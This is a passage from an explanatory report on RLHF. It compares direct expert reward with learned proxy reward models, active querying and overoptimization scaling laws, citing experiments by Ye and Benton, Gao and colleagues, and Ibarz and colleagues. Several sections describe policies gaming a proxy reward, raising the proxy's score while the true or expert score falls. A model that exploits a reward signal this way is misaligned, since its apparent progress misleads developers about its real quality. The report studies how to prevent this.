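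The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert judge. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output it judged, then scored it from 0 to 100. Repeated scores for the same story varied by four or five points, so the expert was somewhat noisy, as a person would be.

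#### The ceiling from direct expert reward

Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judged samples. This training raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton treat this gain as the maximum and report what share of it each method that used fewer expert scores recovered. On the story task, a method that recovers 80% gains about 31 points.

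The ceiling is where they chose by hand to stop training, because the policy's outputs collapsed into a few similar patterns when they trained further. The story experiments had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model. Training therefore needs a way to preserve variety even when an expert judges every rollout.

The methods that needed fewer expert judgments used a proxy, another copy of the model being trained, to grade outputs. Given only the expert's grading instructions, the proxy recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. Within a few hundred steps, the policy learned to get high scores from the proxy while its scores from the expert fell. Ye and Benton then improved the proxy by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it on the expert's judgments.

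| Who graded the rollouts | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% by definition | 100% by definition |
| Proxy with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with improved instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on less expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
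| Proxy fine-tuned on more expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

#### Changing the proxy's instructions

The improved instructions were mostly rubrics, or detailed marking schemes. The expert model wrote each rubric after studying ten outputs alongside its own critiques and the proxy's. For the story task, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics at a time, checked them against 800 expert judgments and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 more expert judgments to see whether the policy had begun to exploit the proxy. If it had, they generated new rubrics and continued training.

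The story run used about 3,000 expert samples over four rounds. Most went into choosing between rubrics and watching for overoptimization, and only a few went into the rubrics themselves. Almost all the improvement came before the second rewrite. For research plans, rubrics recovered slightly less than the proxy's original instructions did, so Haiku 4.5 apparently gained nothing from more precise grading instructions.

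Giving the proxy complete examples of the expert's grading mostly didn't help, but a version with separate examples for each story prompt recovered about 35% of the gain with 5,000 expert samples. Ye and Benton also tried rewriting the policy's instructions without reinforcement learning. This gained nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

#### Fine-tuning the proxy

Fine-tuning worked much better. The proxy learned to reproduce the expert's critique and score, first on outputs of the untrained policy and then, every few hundred steps, on the policy's latest outputs. For stories, a run that started with 20,000 expert samples and added 10,000 per round recovered the full gain. Runs that started with 3,000 or 9,000 samples and added half that number per round recovered about 80%, partly because training became unstable in later rounds. For research plans, starting with 3,000 samples and adding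 1,500 per round was enough to recover the full gain.

On the story task, fine-tuning on a very small set made the proxy agree less with the expert than before, and it took thousands of samples to reverse this. Researchers who can collect only a few hundred expert judgments may therefore do better with rubrics.

If direct training required about 100,000 judgments and a human expert needed half an hour to judge each research plan, the judging would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. A tenth as many judgments would take two and a half years, a large enough saving to make the project feasible, though still expensive.

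Most of the saving seems to depend on the written critiques. Ye and Benton trained another proxy on scores alone, with the same number of expert samples as the run that recovered the full gain. The policy began to exploit this proxy within 200 steps in every round, even though each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert. A proxy that learned from critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores. The critique-only proxy first wrote its own assessments given the critique, then trained on those assessments with the critique removed.

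Direct reward used the expert's scores but not the critiques, which complicates the comparison. The proxies needed fewer samples partly because they used more of the information in each one. Developers also have a reason to use a reward model if their experts prefer to write comments, because a reinforcement learning algorithm cannot use a comment as a reward. But experts with unlimited time could add a score.

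#### Choosing samples and testing the proxy

Ye and Benton also tested whether choosing samples carefully would improve the proxy's instructions. They compared random samples with those on which the proxy's own grades varied most and those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. None of the three methods was better than the others, and two sets of instructions written from the same samples differed more than the methods' averages. But they tested only proxies with changed instructions, which can take in just five or ten examples at a time. Choosing samples carefully might still help a fine-tuned proxy, which learns from thousands.

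They looked for a way to predict whether a proxy would be useful before training a policy on it. Each prompt has several rollouts, and a rollout's advantage is its score relative to the others for the same prompt. For a small training step of size η,

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

Suppose the policy writes two stories equally often, and the expert scores them 60 and 40. If the proxy assigns them advantages of +1 and −1, the average product of the expert's score and the proxy's advantage is 10, and training should raise the expert's score. If the advantages are swapped, the average is −10 and the score should fall. Ye and Benton therefore measured the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's.

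Among proxies built in similar ways, those with a higher correlation usually gave better results. But the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, even though the formula overwhelmingly predicted improvement. One possible reason is that an output can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which lowers the score much more than a typical small improvement raises it. Measuring the correlation well also took about 1,000 expert samples, so the test requires a lot of expert input.

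Another experiment resembles Gleave's proposal to retrain the policy after each correction of the reward model. Ye and Benton used fine-tuned proxies from different rounds to train new policies from scratch. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which had been fine-tuned only on outputs of the untrained policy, did not. So the later judgments helped by correcting the reward model, and that benefit carried over to a policy that had not produced the judged outputs.

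These results support the view that reward models mainly save expert labour. The best proxies matched direct expert reward, so a developer with free and immediate expert scores would have had little reason to build a proxy. The main weakness of the evidence is that the same AI expert supplied the rewards and measured the results. If a policy learned to exploit errors in the expert's judgment, its score would rise and this would be mistaken for progress. In a study with human experts, a second group of judges might notice the problem. The study also covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and runs with identical data sometimes differed considerably.

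### Why DPO is not direct human reward

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, but comparisons between DPO and RLHF do not test direct human reward against a learned reward model. In the cleanest of these comparisons, the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues, training without the reward model gave clearly worse results, but no person judged any new summaries during training.

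In Chaudhari and colleagues' formal account of training, the reward for an output comes either from a human or from a function learned from human feedback. Standard DPO has no step that assigns a reward to a new output. The policy could therefore develop a habit that appears in none of the pairs people judged beforehand, such as ending every summary with a joke. Nothing in the data would discourage the jokes and nobody would see them, whereas a person who rewarded every rollout would see the first one.

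The direct version of the translation experiment had the same limitation, since it reused 800 old ratings and no one rated the new translations. In both experiments the reward model helped by scoring new outputs. Human judges could do that too if their time cost nothing, so neither result shows that a reward model would do better than human judges.

Developers could bring DPO closer to direct human reward by having people compare two new outputs at every step and using each comparison only once. A run of 100,000 rollouts would then take 50,000 comparisons, and every update would wait for the judges. The policy would still learn differently. DPO changes the policy only slightly when it already predicts the judge's choice with confidence, much as TAMER learns little from approval it had already predicted. COACH has no prediction to compare with the feedback, so the trainer decides how strongly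 to reward behaviour the agent has already learned.

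## Experiments on choosing which outputs to ask people about

Developers who train a reward model can save more labour by choosing carefully which outputs people compare, a practice called active querying. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues sometimes got better results from random clips than from selected ones, and Ye and Benton gained nothing by selecting the samples they used to write a proxy's instructions. In more recent experiments with language models, selection, sometimes combined with newer judgments, reportedly cut the number of labels by a factor of two to ten, but people did not answer the selected questions in any of these experiments.

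### How the method picks a question

Most versions rely on an ensemble, a group of reward models that train on the same judgments but start from different random weights. The models make similar predictions about familiar kinds of answers and different ones about unfamiliar kinds. For each prompt, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several candidate answers.
2. For every possible pair of answers, each model in the ensemble predicts the chance that a person would prefer one to the other.
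3. The algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance, which is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean.
4. A person compares the two answers.
5. Developers update the ensemble, and usually the policy as well, and move on to new prompts.

Suppose a user asks for advice about a late rent payment, and an ensemble of three models makes these predictions:

| Pair of answers | Predicted chance that a person prefers the one named first | Variance | Expected information |
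|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or rude | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.0003 | 0.002 bits |
| Brief or detailed | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.19 bits |
| Two wordings of the same advice | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |

The algorithm selects the brief and detailed answers for people to compare, because the models' predictions differ for that pair. All three models already predict that people prefer politeness, so another judgment about it would change little. They also all predict that the two wordings are equally good, so the algorithm does not select that pair. A simpler rule that picked the pair with the average prediction closest to 0.5 could not distinguish the two wordings from the brief and detailed answers, because the average is 0.5 for both pairs.

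After people have compared more pairs of brief and detailed answers, the three predictions might settle at 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. The variance would then be about 0.0003, so the algorithm would ask about something else. Nearly a third of people would still prefer the brief answer, and collecting more judgments would not change their preference.

The last column of the table shows an alternative to variance, the amount of information that the person's choice should provide about which model is right. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, give the standard formula:

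expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p, which is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term measures how unpredictable the choice is overall. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if developers knew which model was right.

Variance and expected information rank the three pairs in the same order, but they can disagree on others. Predictions of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 have a variance of 0.015, compared with 0.005 for predictions of 0.81, 0.9 and 0.99. Yet the expected information is 0.044 bits for the first set and 0.052 bits for the second. Variance doesn't take into account that a person's choice is strong evidence against a model that gave it a probability of only 1%.

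### Informative questions and promising answers

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that an informative question is not always useful. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm chose two for comparison. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons simulated the rater. The researchers never trained Gemini Nano itself. Their finished system wrote 100 answers and returned the one its learned reward model scored highest.

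They compared choosing pairs at random with three other methods. Boltzmann exploration favours answers with high predicted scores and ignores uncertainty. A method they call infomax picks the pair with the highest variance. Double Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the ensemble and takes the answer that model scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different answer. The rater compares these two answers, each of which might therefore be the best.

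Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the quality that random selection reached after 30,000. All the candidate answers came from one unchanged model, so none of this saving came from newer outputs. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. The researchers suspect that it used comparisons on answers that earlier judgments had already shown to be poor. For example, learning which of two rude answers people dislike less does little to identify the best answer.

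Double Thompson sampling clearly beat Boltzmann exploration, the best of the tested methods that use a single reward model. In one case, the simulated rater preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, and both methods predicted the wrong winner at some point. The range of uncertainty in double Thompson sampling's ensemble still included the right winner, so the method kept testing the question and corrected its prediction. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still predicted the wrong winner after 40,000 comparisons.

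A tenfold saving in labels can also correspond to a modest difference in quality, because reward models can improve slowly as labels are added. At the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured, ten times as many comparisons would add less than four percentage points to a reward model's accuracy.

### Matching 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000

Some of the same researchers later trained the policy as well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They trained it on 200,000 prompts, on topics from creative writing to maths, and tested it on 1,000 others. They simulated the rater with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both answers, and the researchers then picked a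 winner at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into probabilities.

The team at Google DeepMind compared four algorithms:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every choice on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- **Periodic RLHF** pauses after every 25,600 choices and trains a new reward model and policy on all the choices so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
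- **Online RLHF** updates the reward model and policy after every 64 choices. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF, but the rater compares whichever of the 120 possible pairs has the highest variance in an ensemble of 100.

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF using fewer than 20,000 choices, compared with 200,000 for offline RLHF. The simulated rater that made the choices also judged the results, by comparing each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

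#### Fresh judgments and chosen questions

The tenfold saving comes from two changes. The first, from offline to online RLHF, mainly adds fresh judgments and frequent updates. The second, from online RLHF to information-directed exploration, adds the choice of questions and the ensemble this requires. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous but give a number only for the two combined, so the saving from active querying alone must be less than tenfold and could be much less.

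Online RLHF also needed a fix to its training rule because performance in earlier versions collapsed after some number of batches. If the reward model predicts a 70% chance that one answer beats another, the basic rule gives the better answer a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The researchers add a small positive number to both signals. Adding 0.05, for example, would make them +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse and worked better than lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy. Some of the gain over earlier online methods therefore comes from this fix rather than from the choice of questions for the rater.

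The ensemble adds little computation because its members share one large network and differ only in small networks on top, which add well under 5% to the parameter count. Part of each small network keeps its random starting weights for the whole run, which helps keep the members' predictions different where they have little data.

In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a person's choice between them would reveal at most a preference in wording. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading of the comment is right.

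#### Training without a reward model

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on fresh choices, without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF. Online RLHF also used fresh judgments, so this is evidence that a reward model saves labels even when the judgments are up to date. It does not prove that a reward model is necessary, because other researchers have reported promising results without one, and this team may have put more work into the methods it favoured.

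The details of online RLHF suggest that much of the saving comes from using the reward model to find the best and worst answers. For every pair that the rater compares, the policy trains on about four pairs. One is the judged pair, and another is made up of the answers to the same prompt with the highest and lowest predicted scores. The other two come from a new prompt that the rater never sees. People could judge all four pairs with about four times as much labour. But without a reward model, a person would have to read all 16 answers in a set to find the best and worst, and there are two such sets for each comparison the rater makes.

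#### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper also claims a thousandfold gain at one million labels, but this is a projection. The researchers fitted a curve to the win rates of each method and extended it:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The win rate is 50% when n equals a and approaches 100% as n grows, with b determining how fast it rises.

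On the extended curves, information-directed exploration with one million choices matches offline RLHF with one billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 the researchers collected. Extending the curves that far makes the result sensitive to small errors in b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230.

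The simulated rater is also a problem because, as in Ye and Benton's experiments, one model both supplies the judgments and measures the results, so a policy that exploited that model's errors would appear to improve. Extending the results to a billion choices also assumes that there is that much more to learn from the rater. The measured tenfold gain is better supported, but outside researchers would have trouble repeating it because the prompts are internal to Google and the paper deliberately omits many details.

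### Smaller savings in other experiments

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active querying reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. The 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano reported a larger gain, for a reward model alone. Several of the smaller gains also depend on having the system label the easy cases itself.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applied this combination to DPO. The experiments used an existing set of about 62,000 labelled comparisons and hid each label until the method selected that comparison. DPO's implied scores predict which answer people prefer. When the two scores differ by less than 1.5, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer is below 82%, and the method uses the human label. Otherwise it trains on its own prediction as if it were a label.

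This method used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000. Stopping ordinary DPO early would have saved almost as many labels, since it had already reached 58.60 after 35,700. Most of the improvement came from a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while scores on school maths and general knowledge fell.

When Ji and colleagues dropped the high-confidence cases instead of training on predicted labels, the advantage disappeared. The average was about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly below ordinary DPO with fewer labels, so choosing which labels to request did not help by itself. One reason may be that the method uses only the gap between two scores, so it can't distinguish a known tie from a pair it has little information about. The researchers' proven limit on queries also applies to a simpler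 algorithm, not to the practical method.

#### Asking about some prompts and not others

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEA, which combines an ensemble with continuous training of the policy. SEA chooses one answer by Thompson sampling. When people are paid to label, it pairs that answer with the one that makes the result of the comparison most uncertain. It uses a different rule with live users, who have to read whatever the system shows them. Methods like this rely on ensembles because calculating the uncertainty exactly is intractable for large language models.

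Singhal and colleagues extended the idea to the choice of prompts. For each batch of 128 prompts, the policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 small reward models selects the answer it scores highest. If all 20 select the same answer, the ensemble labels a pair of answers to that prompt. If their selections vary widely, the method requests a judgment instead. The threshold changes with each batch, so developers don't have to set the number of judgments in advance.

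Their main experiment trained a Llama model with one billion parameters three times and used another reward model as the judge. Over the three runs, the methods requested these numbers of judgments:

| Method | Judgments | Computing, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fresh answers, with every prompt judged | 192,000 | About 67 |
| SEA | 135,900 | About 170 |
| AERO | 81,800 | About 160 |

AERO generally achieved a higher win rate than the others for the same number of judgments. It also beat a version that sent the same proportion of prompts to the judge at random. The second comparison is the cleanest evidence among these experiments that choosing the questions matters, because the two versions differed only in which prompts received a real judgment.

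If people supplied the labels, AERO would save about $66,000 in labelling compared with DPO and add less than $200 in computing, at the earlier hypothetical prices of 60 cents per comparison and $2 per GPU-hour. These models are very small, though, and generating 20 answers to every prompt would cost much more with a large one.

The quality of the trained models is less certain. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, AERO beat SEA by about one percentage point with a small Qwen model and roughly tied with it with both Llama models. On Arena-Hard, a test with 500 prompts, the largest AERO model won 17.2% of comparisons after a correction for style, against 17.7% for ordinary DPO and 17.0% for the model before training. The margins of error overlap, so this test shows no clear benefit from any of the methods.

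The ensemble's own labels were also often wrong. In an audit of 6,381 of them, 76.4% matched the judge's, even though the method had selected the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. Singhal and colleagues use these labels to train the policy but never the ensemble, which would otherwise be trained on its own errors.

### When a model is confidently wrong

In maths training, a label is the correct answer to a problem. Once someone has supplied it, a program can score every attempt. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies which problems are worth labelling. When a problem has no label, a common substitute is to treat the model's most frequent answer as correct. This works at first, but training reinforces wrong majority answers, so they become more common and performance eventually collapses.

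The researchers allowed themselves labels for 20% of the problems. For Qwen3-8B, average scores on six maths tests were as follows:

| Labels used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 35.5 |
| 20%, where the model's answers varied most | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by the researchers' method, CARE | 43.6 |
| 100% | 44.6 |

Labelling the problems on which the model's answers varied most was hardly better than labelling problems chosen at random, and neither was clearly better than using no labels. Variation is a poor guide here because the model's answers agree on the most damaging errors.

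CARE estimates how much a correct label would change the training signal. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and answers 12 five times and 15 three times. Training without a label rewards the five attempts that gave 12, the majority answer. If the correct answer is 15, a label reverses the signal. If neither answer is correct, no attempt should be rewarded, so the label cancels the signal, which is half as large a change as reversing it. CARE trains two small networks to predict, before anyone supplies the label, whether the majority answer is right and how large the change would be if it is wrong.

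CARE then keeps the majority answers that seem most reliable, requests labels for the problems where labels should make the most difference, and discards the rest. Discarding problems makes the comparison hard to interpret, because the other methods in the table kept their unreliable majority answers. When Wang and colleagues removed all unlabelled problems from those methods, those methods scored better. Some of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding bad labels rather than from choosing good questions. Still, with labels for 40% of the problems, CARE matched full labelling on a smaller Qwen model.

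A reward model could cause the same problem with human judgments. If every member of an ensemble has learned to overrate long answers, the variance of their predictions will be low, so the algorithm won't select outputs that would reveal the error. Randomly chosen outputs would sometimes reveal it, so a cautious developer would include some for people to judge.

### Why people would probably save less than simulated raters

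The simulated rater used with Gemini Nano gave the same verdict on a repeated question only about 62% of the time, and active querying still worked. But its mistakes were independent of each other and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. People also misread answers, get tired and share biases, and the resulting errors may be more common on the questions that an algorithm selects.

Even a moderate rise in errors could cancel the benefit of selecting pairs. Suppose people identify the better answer 75% of the time on random pairs but only 60% of the time on selected ones. If nothing is known about a pair beforehand, a verdict provides 0.19 bits of information about which answer is better for a random pair and 0.03 bits for a selected one. Each bit about a selected pair would then have to be more than six times as useful as a bit about a random pair for selection to match random choice.

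Selected comparisons may also take people longer to judge. One prompt in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues is about why the US government restricted private holdings of gold in 1933. The least informative pair of answers is two nearly identical sentences, while the most informative is two explanations, each several paragraphs long, that support the same conclusion with different reasoning. If such comparisons took three times as long as random ones, a tenfold reduction in judgments would reduce labour only about threefold.

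Robotics researchers have tried to account for human effort when choosing questions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) describe a robot that chooses both the situation to ask about and the form of feedback. It could ask a person to approve an action, correct it or demonstrate a better one, for example. The choice depends on how informative each form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method only in simulation and assumed that any feedback given is "immediate and accurate".

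Delay is a serious problem for methods that update after every few judgments. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices require more than 300 updates. If labellers returned one batch a day, collecting all the choices would take about ten months. Under the contract Lambert describes, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, there would be only six updates, each after more than 3,000 choices. The algorithm would have to select every question in a batch before seeing any of that batch's answers, so it might ask hundreds of questions about the same uncertainty when a few would have resolved it.

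Large batches also mean that more of the judgments are about outputs from an older version of the model. Periodic RLHF, which collects 25,600 choices per round, is closer to large-batch collection than online RLHF is. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic RLHF's advantage over offline RLHF grows as the rounds get shorter. Short rounds are feasible for a company with many users who compare answers inside its product, but not for one that sends difficult questions to a few specialists.

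### Why choosing questions usually takes a reward model

Active querying reduces the number of human judgments in a training run. In most versions, the reward model chooses which outputs people see, as well as scoring the outputs that nobody judges. A developer who removed it would lose the savings in human labelling from both.

Choosing which outputs to ask people about doesn't always require a separate reward model. Ji and colleagues use the scores implied by DPO, and Zhang and colleagues add a bonus to the DPO objective that steers the policy towards outputs unlike those people have already compared. CARE uses its two small classifiers. But each method needs an estimate of what existing judgments leave uncertain, and that estimate usually comes from a learned predictor.

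These experiments don't give a developer with unlimited free human judgments a reason to train a reward model. If a prompt had 16 answers, people could compare all 120 pairs, so the developer wouldn't need to predict which comparison would be most informative. Comparing every pair for the 200,000 prompts in the DeepMind experiment would take 24 million comparisons, or 1.2 million hours at three minutes each.

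For developers with a fixed budget, the main benefit of careful selection may be better judgments. If it cut the number of comparisons to a tenth, experts could spend ten times as long on each. That would suit the slower, more careful oversight that Shlegeris recommends, and the extra time might partly make up for the selected questions being harder. But the comparisons would be chosen to suit one policy and the uncertainties of one reward model, so the judgments might be less useful for training the next model than the same number of judgments on randomly chosen comparisons.

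## Experiments on whether more or fresher judgments stop overoptimization

Developers can collect extra human judgments to make a learned reward harder to exploit. A larger set should leave the reward model with fewer mistakes, and fresh judgments of the current policy's outputs should correct the mistakes that the policy is exploiting. If enough judgments could end overoptimization, developers could fix the main drawback of reward models with more labelling. Otherwise, direct human reward would keep an advantage over reward models however many labels developers collected.

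Testing this with people is expensive because researchers need accurate scores for the outputs of many policies at many stages of training. Most of the experiments use a large model or a program in place of human judges.

### A large reward model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the set-up that several later studies copy. They took the reward model from the InstructGPT project, which has six billion parameters, and treated its scores as the gold reward. The experiment had four steps:

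1. A policy that had already learned from human demonstrations wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT's prompts.
2. The gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one, which gave 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized against each proxy and recorded both scores as the optimization went on.

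They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the proxy score, and in most runs they set the KL penalty to zero. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The gold reward model has its own flaws, so a policy that maximized its reward would not write the answers people most want. The gold model and the proxies are also all GPT-3 models, which may make the gold model easier for a proxy to imitate than people are. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models might keep their results from applying to real labelling.

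### The fitted curves and the best time to stop

The results follow two simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Then

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The constant α reflects how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly exploitation of the proxy lowers it. Both constants differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written β.

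For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, then tested one as a prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted in a later experiment with n up to 60,000.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

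best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

reinforcement learning: α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the best stopping point is d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

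Choosing among 22,000 answers would be no better than choosing among six. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the best stopping point is d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, where the gold reward is about 1.8. The gain would fall to zero by d = 12.2.

If extra judgments reduced β in the best-of-n example from 0.25 to 0.2, the peak would move to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and its height would rise from 1 to 1.25. The developer could optimize further, but optimizing past the new peak would still make results worse.

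### What more comparisons bought

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons while keeping the proxy at 12 million parameters. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Above that number they all improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training once on four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, while training four times on the same comparisons gave none.

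A simple model of noise explains part of the benefit. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then partly means choosing a lucky error. The share of the apparent improvement that is real is

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of error)

If the error variance is a quarter of the gold score's variance, 80% of the improvement is real. Halving the error variance raises the share to 89%.

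But this kind of error can't make the gold score fall, because part of every apparent improvement is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If a proxy learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, it keeps rewarding length even in absurdly long answers. More comparisons of ordinary answers would make its scores less noisy but wouldn't correct this.

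#### A formula for the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak:

largest gain in gold reward ≈ a + b√(log M)

M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted constants. The gold model was a Llama reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

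The proof behind the formula assumes that each answer's quality is a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the quality of any others, so a policy can't do better on average than the best of 2M draws. That average improves very slowly with M. The best of 100 draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

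If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by about 12%, and doubling it from its level at 10,000 would take 10^16 comparisons. The distance to which developers can safely optimize also grows only with the logarithm of M. On this account more judgments always help, but labelling more of the same kind of output would cost more than a developer could pay before it eliminated overoptimization.

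The exact shape is less certain than the general slowdown, because a plain logarithm of M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0%. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts. They trained no policies by reinforcement learning. Their proof assumes that earlier judgments don't affect which answers are compared next, so it doesn't limit what fresh judgments can achieve.

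### Frozen and updated reward models in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared reward models that kept learning during training with reward models that had stopped learning. The agents played nine games. Each agent first imitated human play, then trained on a learned reward while a judge compared short clips of its play. In most runs, the judge was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The largest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training.

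The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful of these runs and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although this reward model had learned from all 6,800 comparisons before training began, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the agent found behaviour that the reward model overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the real score fell sharply.

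Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When judgments continued during training, the agent sometimes exploited the reward model for a while, especially if the labels were noisy, but as soon as the behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips and the judge marked it down. Christiano and colleagues had already seen persistent exploitation in Pong when they collected every comparison at the start.

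This is strong evidence for fresh judgments in particular, because the frozen model had learned from as many comparisons as the updated one. Its comparisons included clips of a skilled agent, but a different one that had not found the same loopholes. However, six of the nine games had no comparable collapse, and Ye and Benton's later proxies worked well for new policies.

#### The part played by demonstrations

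The demonstrations solved a different problem, which is that a judge can only reward what an agent does, and an agent that starts with random moves may never do anything worth rewarding. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Hero, extra comparisons helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

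Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. Just a fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode of play, made a significant difference in the games that benefited. The researchers also generated labels automatically. They paired clips recorded just after the agent had learned to imitate the demonstrations with clips of human play, and marked the human clip as better. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore but hurt performance in Breakout, where the human players had not used the best strategy.

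Even unlimited human judgments would not have replaced the demonstrations in the hardest games, because without demonstrations, a person watching every step would have seen nothing to praise.

### Repeated rounds of collection

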